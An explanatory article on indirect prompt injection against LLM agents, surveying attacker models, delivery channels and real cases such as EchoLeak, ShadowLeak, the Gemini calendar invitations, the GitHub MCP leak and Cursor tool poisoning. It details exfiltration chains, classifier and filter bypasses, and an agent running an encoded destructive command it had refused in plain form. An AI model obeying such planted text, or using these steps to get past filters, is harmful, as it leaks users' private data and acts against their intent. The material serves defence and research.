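# Attackers Who Can Only Write Content: Indirect Prompt Injection Through Pages, Messages, Documents and Tools

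## Who is the attacker who can write only content?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker puts text in a web page, an email, a shared file or another source that the software will read while doing a task for an honest user, and the model then follows part of that text as if it were an instruction. The attacker is an outsider who needs neither an account on the system nor a conversation with the user.

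The attacker is a *content writer*, someone who can place text or images where an AI system will read them but cannot write the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the user's message. *Planted text* is what the content writer has put there for the system to read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the everyday example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV that instructs the model to approve it. The candidate wrote only the CV, which the recruiter had asked for.

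### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. To use such a model for chat, developers store the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and its content. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains that a template turns this list into a single sequence, usually with control tokens to mark where each message begins and who is speaking. These markers are conventions that differ even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were trained from the same base model. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

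The sequence contains more than conversation. A retrieval system searches a collection for passages related to a query and adds them to the sequence. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through tools and reading the results, each of which is added as it arrives. It acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests for software to do something, such as send an email or fetch a page. The *context* is all the text the model has at one moment: the system prompt, user message, earlier steps, retrieved documents and tool results. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts agents with stateless models, which take one input and produce one output. An agent keeps state over many turns, so a sentence it reads at one step can affect what it does several steps later.

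Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write the agent's decision at step *t* as

T_t = A(I_sys, I_u, H_{t−1}, C_t)

where A is the agent, I_sys the system instruction, I_u the user's query, H_{t−1} the record of earlier tool calls and their results, and C_t whatever outside content has just come in. The output T_t is either nothing or a tool call, which consists of a function name and its arguments. The notation keeps the four inputs apart. The model receives them end to end, as stretches of one sequence.

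Developers do try to rank the text a model reads by authority. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives every instruction an authority level. An early version, quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, classes tool outputs and file attachments as untrusted data, and any instructions inside them as information rather than commands. The rule is sensible, but training can only make a model more likely to follow it. An operating system refuses to open a file when the permission is missing, but a model has no comparable internal check to stop it from carrying out an instruction in a web page.

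*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how weak the markers are. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model. Tokens from the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text, so the scores followed the style of the text rather than its markers. In another test, text written in the style of a user but labelled as a tool result scored 88% user and 9% tool in one model.

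The finding matters here because the content writer controls the style of the text, even though the operator controls the markers. A classifier's reading of activations does not by itself explain behaviour, and the gardening conversation is a single case. But the same researchers also examined 1,000 attempts to make an agent send private data to an outsider, and the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

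### What the content writer can and cannot do

The content writer's only power is to write to at least one source that the system will read. The content writer cannot edit the system prompt, the user's message, the model or the code of its tools. Ying and colleagues set the same limits on their attacker and distinguish two attacks by where the hostile text δ enters. In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker is the user and adds δ to the ordinary query, which becomes I_u ⊕ δ. In *indirect prompt injection*, the query is unchanged and the outside content becomes C_t ⊕ δ.

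*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a narrow example of this attacker, a seller who wants an assistant to recommend the seller's own product. The seller can write only the content attached to that product. The user's private notes, the public facts about competing products, the agent's permissions, its retrieval mechanism and the screen on which the user decides are all out of the seller's reach. The seller doesn't know who the user is, but the agent can look up the user's preferences. General instructions, written in advance without personal details, can lead the agent to do this and build a personal case for the product. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the full attack raised the rate at which users approved the product by 34 to 77 percentage points on average, depending on the environment. All the users were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of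 how often real buyers would give in, but they do show that not knowing the user limits the attacker less than one might expect.

### Where the idea came from

Prompt injection got its name before anyone had studied how outsiders could use it. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term in September 2022 for a trick that Riley Goodside had just published. Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such instructions.

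Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds its query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar interface to language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. In 2025 David C similarly argued that there may never be an equivalent fix, because a database engine processes instructions and data differently, while a model only ever predicts the next token. This argument is about whether prevention can be guaranteed, and it leaves open how rare successful attacks could become.

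In Goodside's examples, the same person typed the hostile text and used the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues separated the two roles in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They first built mock applications on OpenAI models, with search, email and address book tools that returned prepared content. Greshake told Vice that the team got access to Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, after the preprint came out, and that the techniques worked there too.

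The Bing demonstration used a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where the chatbot could read the page the user had open. The researchers put their instructions in HTML comments, which are part of a page's source but are not displayed by the browser. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then began to ask about his plans, his work and whether he wrote under his real name. Once it had a name, it offered him a link containing a code derived from that name. In the planted text, the researchers had given Bing Chat a goal and told it to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but had not specified a technique or topic. At that time, Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a known kind of jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's restrictions), but Greshake and colleagues found that similar text got through when it came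 from a page.

These demonstrations did not include success rates. The researchers kept the page on their own machine and played the victim by opening it themselves. They showed that the model would follow a stranger's text, which was news in early 2023, but did not address how a stranger would get a real person to open the page.

### The confused deputy

This kind of failure had a name in computer security, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler wrote debugging output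 over the billing records, because it had permission to write to that file even though the user did not.

Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to state which one a given write relied on. He favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user would then pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not pass one for the billing file without having it.

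An agent that handles someone's email is a deputy in this sense. It has the user's access to the mailbox, and it forms its next tool call partly from the words of a stranger's message. The stranger has a weaker claim than the customer at Tymshare, who was at least a legitimate user of the compiler with a proper channel for naming a file. According to David C, programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so the sensible course is to limit what it may do.

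### Four steps, and a refund

Every attack by a content writer must complete four steps. Someone places the text, the system reads it, the model acts on it, and the action has an effect. Suppose an online shop runs an agent that works through the support queue each morning at an employee's request. The agent can look up orders, write replies and issue refunds. A customer whose return period has expired files a ticket asking for a refund and adds a fake staff note that presents the refund as already approved.

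The attacker can easily place the text because the form accepts whatever a visitor types, but the agent may never read it. A spam filter may discard the ticket, the software may cut off a long message before the planted passage, or, if the agent relies on search results, the search may return other tickets.

People usually mean the third step when they talk about prompt injection. The model reads the ticket and produces a tool call for a refund that the shop's policy rules out. But the honest part of the ticket also asks for a refund, and the shop wants its agent to consider that request. A rule to ignore anything in a ticket that resembles a demand would stop the agent from doing its job. The planted passage differs from the honest request because it claims an authority that its writer lacks.

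Even then the customer has no money. The payment software may check the return date for itself, or hold the refund until an employee approves it. If it simply executes the call, the attack has succeeded. As a product of conditional probabilities,

P(success) = P(placed) × P(read | placed) × P(acted on | read) × P(effect | acted on)

and a defence that halves any one factor, leaving the others as they were, halves the whole. Repetition works for the attacker. If each ticket had a 2% chance and the attempts were independent, a hundred tickets would give about an 87% chance of at least one refund. Real attempts are seldom independent, because the same wording sent to the same model tends to fail in the same way.

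Published success rates often cover only part of the chain. When Ye and colleagues tested whether an agent would upload a file of secrets, they asked it to summarise the page that held the hostile text, which made the first two steps certain. Ordinary planted commands succeeded in 26% of trials on one model and in 0 to 2% on the others. Those rates are for an agent that has already read the text. The rate would be lower for a page left on the open web for some agent to find, but such a test cannot measure how much lower.

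### Attackers with other kinds of access

If the shop lets customers type to the same agent in a chat window, the customer becomes the user, and the same false note becomes a direct injection because its place in the context has changed. A malicious user usually starts with only the access the operator grants to any customer, while a content writer reaches an agent working with someone else's access, which may include a mailbox or a company's files.

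Someone who poisons training data also writes content, sometimes on the same kind of public page. That text has to reach a developer's training set. Training on it changes the model, so its effects can appear wherever people use the model. An indirect prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and works only while it is in the context, though an agent that saves notes can bring it back later. Greshake and colleagues compared their attack with backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model, and judged that prompt injection requires less skill and money, and almost no control over the model.

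An intruder with system access, for example through a stolen password, can rewrite the system prompt or issue the refund directly, without depending on how the model responds. Passwords and permissions are meant to stop such intruders, but they do little against an attacker who can only write content, because filing a ticket through the ticket form breaks no access rule.

A few cases fall between direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe a website that adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, so that the visitor unknowingly pastes the attacker's words into a chatbot as part of a question. The attacker's text arrives in the user's message, as in a direct injection, but the attacker could write only the website's content.

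## Which pages, messages and documents can an outsider write to?

Most of what an AI assistant reads for its user has some part that strangers can write to. A shop controls its website, but customers write the reviews. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send messages to their private mailbox. The table below compares the main channels. In it, a repository is the shared store where programmers keep a project's code, and an issue is a bug report or request filed for that project.

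| Channel | Who can write | Cost of placing text | Whom it reaches | What makes the system read it | Would a person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own web page | Anyone | Hosting, and the work of drawing visitors | Any system that opens the page | A user's question, a search result or an automatic crawl | Only what the writer leaves visible |
| Comments and reviews on other sites | Account holders; some shops require a purchase | Near zero | The site's existing audience | A request to summarise or compare | Usually, until a moderator removes it |
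| Adverts | Paying advertisers | The price of the advert, and a review | Visitors to the sites that carry it | An agent that takes in the whole page, or an automated advert reviewer | The advert, but perhaps not all the text behind it |
| Emails | Anyone with the address | Near zero | A chosen person or company | A question about the inbox, or a search that matches the email | If they open it and the text is not hidden |
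| Calendar invitations | Anyone with the address, if the calendar's settings allow it | Near zero | A chosen person | A question about the day's events | Yes, in the event's title |
| Shared files and uploads | Anyone who can send or share a file | Near zero | The recipient, or everyone who searches the same folder | A request to use the file, or a wider search | Body text yes, metadata rarely |
| Support tickets | Any customer, often any visitor | Near zero | The company's support agent and staff | Routine work through the queue | Staff who open the ticket |
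| Issues and comments in a public repository | Anyone with an account | Near zero | The project's maintainers and their agents | A request to look at open issues | Yes |
| Files in a repository | Contributors; outsiders can propose changes | Some work, and usually a review | Everyone who works with the code | An agent opening the project | If they read that file |
| Images and screenshots | Anyone who can place a picture in another channel | Near zero for ordinary lettering | The readers of that channel | A model that accepts images | Often, unless the text is faint or tiny |

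This is what it takes to place text once. Finding wording that works and a way to get stolen data back out can take much longer.

### Web pages, comments and adverts

The owner of a web page controls everything in it, including the parts a browser does not display, but still has to get someone's system to open it. Greshake's team opened their own page in the Bing demonstration. A real attacker could try to rank in search results, send people a link, or rely on software that visits pages automatically. The security company Forcepoint, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, lists systems that browse and summarise pages, index them for retrieval, process their metadata or HTML comments, or review them for advertising. Several of these can run unattended, so the attacker does not have to persuade anyone to visit.

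An attacker who comments on someone else's site can reach that site's existing audience. Google's researchers included blogs, forums and comment sections when they searched the web for planted text, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A commenter usually has less control over styling, because many sites accept only plain text, and a moderator may delete the comment. Reviews also let an attacker write about a rival's product, whereas the seller in the shopping experiments described earlier could write only about their own.

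Outsiders can also write listings on maps and video sites. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) warn in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that someone could put instructions in the name of a fake restaurant and wait for people nearby to ask an assistant where to eat, but they did not test this.

Adverts cost money, and the advertising company normally reviews them. If an AI system does the reviewing, attackers can target it too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the first case it has observed of text planted to get past an AI advert reviewer. The text was aimed at the reviewer, so the case doesn't show that an advert can hijack a shopper's agent.

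### What a person sees and what the model receives

A web server sends a source file, which the browser uses to draw the page a person sees. An AI system may receive the source file, text that a program has extracted from it, or a screenshot of the drawn page. An attacker who can write content on the page can exploit any difference between what the model receives and what a person sees.

Greshake's team hid their instructions in HTML comments. An attacker can also make text the same colour as the background, too small to read, or place it outside the visible area. Most visitors never see the text in attributes such as image descriptions either. In documents, text can be hidden in comments, hidden spreadsheet columns and metadata (the stored author, title and keywords). Invisible Unicode characters can hide instructions in a document or in a skill, which is a packaged set of instructions that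 a user installs for an agent.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, define visibility relative to a particular view. Text in an HTML comment is hidden from someone looking at the browser window and visible to someone reading the source. They treat whether a reader could understand the text as a separate question. An encoded string in the middle of a page is visible, but few people would know what it meant. In one of their cases, a user asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to follow the setup instructions in a PDF. Claude refused to run a destructive command written in plain form, then decoded and ran an encoded version of it.

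Hidden text works only if it reaches the model. A program that extracts a page's main text may discard comments and image descriptions, and an agent that works from screenshots never receives them. Text inside a picture reaches a model that accepts images, but a system that handles only extracted text will miss it unless the software also runs character recognition. Unit 42 put a notice at the top of its own report telling AI readers not to extract text from the page's images.

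A screenshot also mixes text from many writers. If an agent operates a web shop from screenshots, a single image may contain the shop's buttons, a customer's review and a third party's advert, without the source code that would help software tell them apart. Nassi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers encoded instructions in images and sound recordings. Altering a picture without people noticing takes more skill than writing words on it.

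Visible text can work just as well as hidden text, because people ask an assistant to summarise a page so that they don't have to read it. They may never see text that would look odd to a careful reader. An injected instruction can also look like ordinary content, because honest documents are full of instructions. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks the reader to send the completed report to an address below. The agent should send the report if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but should only report the request if the user wanted a summary.

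Hidden text, however, may be easier for software to detect, since a scanner can search the full source for passages the browser would not show. Chang and colleagues classify the planted text as visible in five of the six publicly documented attacks they examine. They chose the six for variety, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often attackers hide their text.

### An email to Copilot

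The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, needed one email. Only employees can talk to their company's Copilot, but Copilot searches their mailboxes, and outsiders can write to those. Aim Security found the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) and named the attack. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked.

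The attacker could send the email from any address. Microsoft screened text with a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections, but the researchers got past it by writing their instructions as if for the person receiving the email and never mentioning Copilot or AI.

Copilot then had to find the email. It answers a question by searching the user's mail, files and chats for relevant passages, and a short email on one subject would match few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections headed as guides to different workplace topics, such as taking on new staff or arranging leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. An employee who asked about leave could then bring the attacker's text into Copilot's context along with genuine company documents.

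The instructions were to take the most sensitive information in the context and add it to a web address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. In the first version, the user still had to click the link. The researchers then switched to an image, because a browser fetches images without a click. Microsoft's page accepted images only from a list of approved sites. One of these, a Teams service, fetched outside addresses on request, so the stolen data could reach the attacker's server through Microsoft's system. The researchers also had Copilot leave the email out of the sources it cited.

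The last of the four steps that every such attack must complete took the most work here. The email had to fool a classifier and a language model, but the rest of the chain relied on mistakes in handling links and images, a familiar kind of web security problem. Although an email is easy to send, the attack took a lot of work to develop. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned.

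"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or click anything in it. According to Ravia, the victim still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which would make the question unnecessary, but the technical report describes retrieval in response to a question. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the long email for various topics but gives no success rate.

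Aim found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May, and had finished the repair by the time the flaw became public in June. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and its disclosure reported no exploitation in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers did not have to install anything because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls it the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, though "real-world" refers to the product, since nobody has identified a victim.

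*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes an earlier flaw that left Copilot open to attack by email, which came to light in February 2024. An email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using characters the user could not see. The data was sent out only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

A later attack, ShadowLeak, also used email, this time against ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that researches a question over many steps and can connect to a user's Gmail account. The email contained visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service's own servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on their company's computers. Researchers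 reported the attack in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users here either.

### An invitation to Gemini

Nassi and colleagues needed even less text for their attacks on assistants that run on Gemini, Google's language model. In most of their demonstrations, the planted text was the title of a calendar event. They assumed the attacker knew the victim's email address but had no special training in attacking machine learning systems.

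The invitation first had to appear in the calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. The researchers expected most people to keep the default, and noted that the stricter settings do little against a colleague, boss or former partner, who may have a reason to track the victim.

Next, the user asked Gemini what was on their calendar this week. The part of the assistant that handles the calendar fetched the events and passed them, including the planted title, to the central model, which plans what to do. Google had allowed only the central model to start other parts of the assistant, such as the one that controls devices in the home. This did not help, because the central model had now read the attacker's text too.

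In the planted title, the researchers told Gemini to do nothing until the user said something common, such as "thanks". When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the events, it opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights. In other tests on Android phones, it started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or opened a web page that revealed roughly where the phone was. The delay separated the harmful action from the question that had led Gemini to read the invitation.

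The researchers stole information about meetings by sending two invitations. One made Gemini write out a web address containing the titles of the day's events. The other made it open that address when the user said thanks. The request that reached the outside server contained six meeting titles.

The paper lists 14 attack scenarios that use invitations, emails and shared documents, but the researchers did not test all of them. They took one, disinformation through the assistant's saved memory, from an earlier blog post without reproducing it. They describe another, a self-spreading email worm, as something attackers could build on the email theft. The researchers ran all their tests on their own accounts.

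Their headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. (Their own list puts ten of the 14 there, which is 71%.) They reached it by combining an impact rating with a likelihood score, which is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3. For most of the attacks the ratings were 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target (an email address), 3 for preparation time (less than a day) and 2 for user interaction (a frequent request):

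(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The score measures how easy the attack is to attempt, but none of the six ratings measures how often Gemini follows the planted title. A model that followed one invitation in a hundred would get the same 2.5 as one that followed them all. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the same attack, notes that the planted title can take effect whenever the user asks about the calendar but is not guaranteed to.

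Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. By the time they published, Google had made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, improved its handling of suspicious links and deployed classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations to check the defences. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video against the working product.

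### Shared files and support tickets

A shared file can stay in a folder for years and may reach everyone whose assistant searches that folder. It is a slower route than email, though. Nassi and colleagues class questions about recent documents as less frequent than questions about mail or meetings, so the attacker may have to wait. An attacker can also plant text in an upload that the receiving system already expects, such as a CV sent to a recruiter, and authors could do the same in a scientific paper or a court filing.

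In one case from Chang and colleagues, the attacker needed to control only one spreadsheet cell. A user working in a command-line program asked a model about one customer. The planted instruction applied only to questions about that customer, and it made the model collect information from other rows and print it as a special sequence of characters. The Mac's Terminal program interpreted the sequence and sent out a network request containing the data. A check on the model's tool calls would have found nothing wrong, because the model called no unusual tool and only produced text.

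With support tickets, unlike most email, the agent may start work without a question from anyone. The online shop's agent described earlier reads each new ticket in turn. Nassi and colleagues expect such attacks wherever software automatically runs a model on incoming data, and give Apple Intelligence's notification summaries as an example. Staff can read a ticket's text if they open it, but a company that uses an agent to clear the queue presumably wants them to open fewer tickets.

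### An issue in a public repository

Anyone with an account on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, can normally file an issue on a public repository. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, demonstrated an attack on an agent that read those issues while it also had access to its user's private work.

The agent was Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus. It reached GitHub through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside tools. The server used the user's own account, so the agent could open their private repositories as well as the public one. The researchers gave the demonstration user a public repository containing a simple Pacman game, and several private repositories.

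They filed an issue on the Pacman project. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes it as written like a friendly suggestion. The issue praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and proposed fixing that by gathering material from the author's other repositories. All of its text was visible. A maintainer might have thought it presumptuous, but would have been unlikely to take it for an attack.

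The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, went through the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's files. Because the Pacman repository was public, so was the pull request. It revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The attacker could read all this in the same repository where they had posted the issue, whereas EchoLeak had needed a chain of tricks to get data out of the company.

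Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default. Invariant Labs observes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The demonstration relies on the user doing this or approving the calls without much thought. As a single demonstration on repositories made for the purpose, it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

The attack did not depend on a bug in the server, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports. Every tool worked as intended. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, and advised users to limit an agent to the repositories it needs or to one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but the one-repository limit would clearly have prevented this leak.

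In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began to scan what agents send to public repositories through its hosted server and to block exposed credentials, such as passwords and keys. It named project descriptions, issues and pull request comments as places where instructions could hide. The scan would probably not catch a salary or a travel plan. In December GitHub announced Lockdown mode, an optional setting that hides content in public repositories unless the content's author has push access (permission to change the code directly). According to GitHub's documentation, the setting covers issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

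Lockdown mode would have kept the planted issue away from the agent, but it would also have blocked every honest bug report from a stranger, and those reports are a large part of why public projects accept issues. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) also records a flaw in the setting. When several people shared one running copy of the server, it used the first person's credentials for everyone's Lockdown checks.

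### What a list of channels misses

Suppose an agent reads an invoice that an attacker has written. The attacker could use that one document to try to make the agent pay the invoice, report a total of $50 instead of $500, or wait until the user mentions payment and then send a copy to an outsider. A defence that blocks payments the user did not request would stop the first attack but not the false total. Chang and colleagues use examples like these to argue that people should not treat prompt injection as one kind of attack. Their taxonomy describes each attack along nine dimensions, each with two possible values.

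| Dimension | The two values |
|---|---|
| Source label | The system's policy treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One piece of planted text contains the whole attack, or several pieces each supply a part |
| Presentation visibility | The person checking can see the text, or cannot |
| Instruction interpretability | A person could understand it directly, or would have to decode or translate it |
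| Conditionality | The instruction applies at once, or only if a stated condition holds |
| Agent state modification | The attacker wants no lasting change to the agent, or wants to alter its memory, preferences, skills or settings |
| Topic relation | The instruction is off the topic of the user's task, or on it |
| Intended effect | The attacker wants to change which actions the agent takes, or only their details and the content of the answer |
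| Original-task completion | The attacker wants to disrupt the user's task, or to let it finish correctly |

The values depend on the user's task and the system as well as on the planted text. An email asking for details of a company's plans to go public may be a normal request if it comes from a colleague and an attack if it comes from anyone else. The "email" channel includes both cases. Many companies trust internal mail, so an insider or someone with a stolen account could avoid defences that apply only to outside senders.

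The clearest gap in a list of channels is that it considers one source at a time, while an attacker can split instructions across several. In an attack on Devin, a coding agent, the researcher used two web pages. The first made Devin start a local web server that gave access to its files, then sent it to the second page. The second made Devin open that server to the internet and pass on the address. Programmers start local servers all the time, so a filter that checked only the first page might not flag it. The two calendar invitations to Gemini divided the attack in a similar way. To catch such attacks, a defence has to track what the agent has already read and done.

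Some defences run the agent on a dummy task to see whether outside content changes its behaviour. This test will miss an instruction that applies only when the user asks about a certain customer, or says thanks, because the dummy task doesn't trigger it.

Chang and colleagues also checked nine benchmarks, the standard sets of test attacks that researchers use to compare defences. Any two dimensions can combine in four ways, so the 36 pairs of dimensions give 144 combinations. Nineteen of these combinations appeared in none of the benchmarks. Fifteen of the 19 paired two of the less common values, such as hidden, conditional or fragmented attacks, although only 36 of the 144 combinations were of that kind.

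They then tested whether such gaps could hide weaknesses, using 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an agent handles office tasks such as email and scheduling. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's less expensive models, resisted all 40 attacks. Another model then rewrote each case so that the attack was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action or answer. The delivery route stayed the same. The rewritten attacks succeeded in seven of the 40 cases (17.5%). When each of four defences was added on its own, the success rate ranged from 2.5% to 20%.

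This is a small test of one model, which the researchers picked partly because it had resisted the original cases, so the attack success rate could hardly have fallen. It still shows that a perfect score on one set of planted emails and files may not carry over to others that arrive by the same route. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy does not record whether the attacker used text, an image or sound. For an agent that works from screenshots, the format can determine whether the planted text reaches the model.

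## What more can the author of a tool or skill do?

The attackers described so far wrote text that an honest tool then fetched for an agent. Someone who supplies the tool itself can do more. With a hotel search tool, for example, a guest can write a review, which the tool returns along with the hotel's address and prices. The company that runs the search service chooses every word of every answer. The tool's author writes its description, the text given to the model to explain what the tool does and when to use it. The same company often does both, but these are different powers because the description reaches the model before any answer does.

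### When each text reaches the model

In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connected Claude to GitHub in the Pacman demonstration. In MCP, a program called a server offers one or more tools. When an application connects to the server, the server sends each tool's name, description and list of accepted arguments. The application copies all this into the system prompt before it handles any request, as Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subverting Tool Arguments*. A tool's answers arrive only after the agent calls it.

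An agent skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, such as processing PDF files. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products have adopted it. The only required file has a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain reference files and scripts, which are small programs. The agent loads these parts at different times to save space in its context.

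| Text | Who decides what it contains | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP tool's name and description | The tool's author | When the application connects to the server, before any request |
| A skill's name and description | The skill's author | At startup, for every installed skill |
| A skill's main instructions | The skill's author | When the model judges the skill relevant to a request |
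| A skill's reference files | The skill's author | When the instructions mention them and the agent opens them |
| The output of a skill's script | The skill's author | After the agent runs the script |
| The script's own code | The skill's author | Never, if the agent simply runs it |
| A tool's answer | Whoever runs the service, who may pass on strangers' text | After the agent calls the tool |

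### Reviews, listings and answers

A hotel guest who posts a review can only write content, but how much the review can do depends partly on how a developer labels it. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. Fifteen could collect text from the site for the chatbot to use, but did not separate the owner's text from customers' reviews and comments. About 13% of the online shops in a random sample had already exposed their chatbots to such outside text. Most of the plugins also inserted the collected text without the low-authority role that model developers provide for tool results. In the researchers' tests, injected prompts made chatbots do unrelated tasks in 25–100% of cases when the role boundaries were broken, and in 0–25% when they were intact. Role markers are a weak defense, as the experiments by Ye and colleagues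 suggested, but leaving them out makes injection easier.

The search company also supplies only text for the agent to read, but it has advantages over the guest. It sees each request, including any personal details the agent included, and can tailor its answer. It can send clean results to a security tester and planted text to everyone else, or behave honestly for a year and then start planting text. The requests also give it an easy way to receive stolen data, whereas the EchoLeak researchers had to find a gap in Microsoft's filters. But its text still reaches the agent only as a tool result, after the agent has called the tool.

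A hotel that supplies its own listing has less power than the search company and is in the same position as the seller in the shopping experiments by Wang and colleagues. The assistant in those experiments was proactive, meaning it made suggestions without waiting for a separate request each time. The planted instructions were to do what a helpful assistant does anyway: keep a product in view, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with the next step. Approval of the seller's product rose with all six simulated users in all three agent environments.

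The agent needed no extra permissions and no false facts to do this, so a check on its tool calls would have caught little. When the researchers replayed proposals with parts changed, an accurate match between the product and the user mattered more than extra detail. In longer conversations, the seller's goal could keep shaping the assistant's replies after the user had objected. In a third of the 144 test cases, the product was worse than its rivals on quality and cost, but it never clashed with the user's core requirements. The study therefore did not test whether a seller could push something plainly unsuitable, or whether the text could get past any defence.

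### Tool poisoning

Whoever writes a tool description has the widest reach. The description is in the context before the user's first request and stays there even if the agent never uses the tool. It also sits among the operator's instructions, which developers train models to rank above tool results. Tool descriptions normally consist of directions on how to use the tool, so an order to the agent looks less out of place there than in a hotel review.

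Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's description. The company's researchers demonstrated it on Cursor, a coding agent, with a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a free-text note. In the description, they told the agent to read the user's configuration file and SSH key (a secret file for logging in to other computers) and put the contents in the note. Cursor did this, and the secrets went to the attacker's server in an ordinary tool call. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid the part of the note that contained the key.

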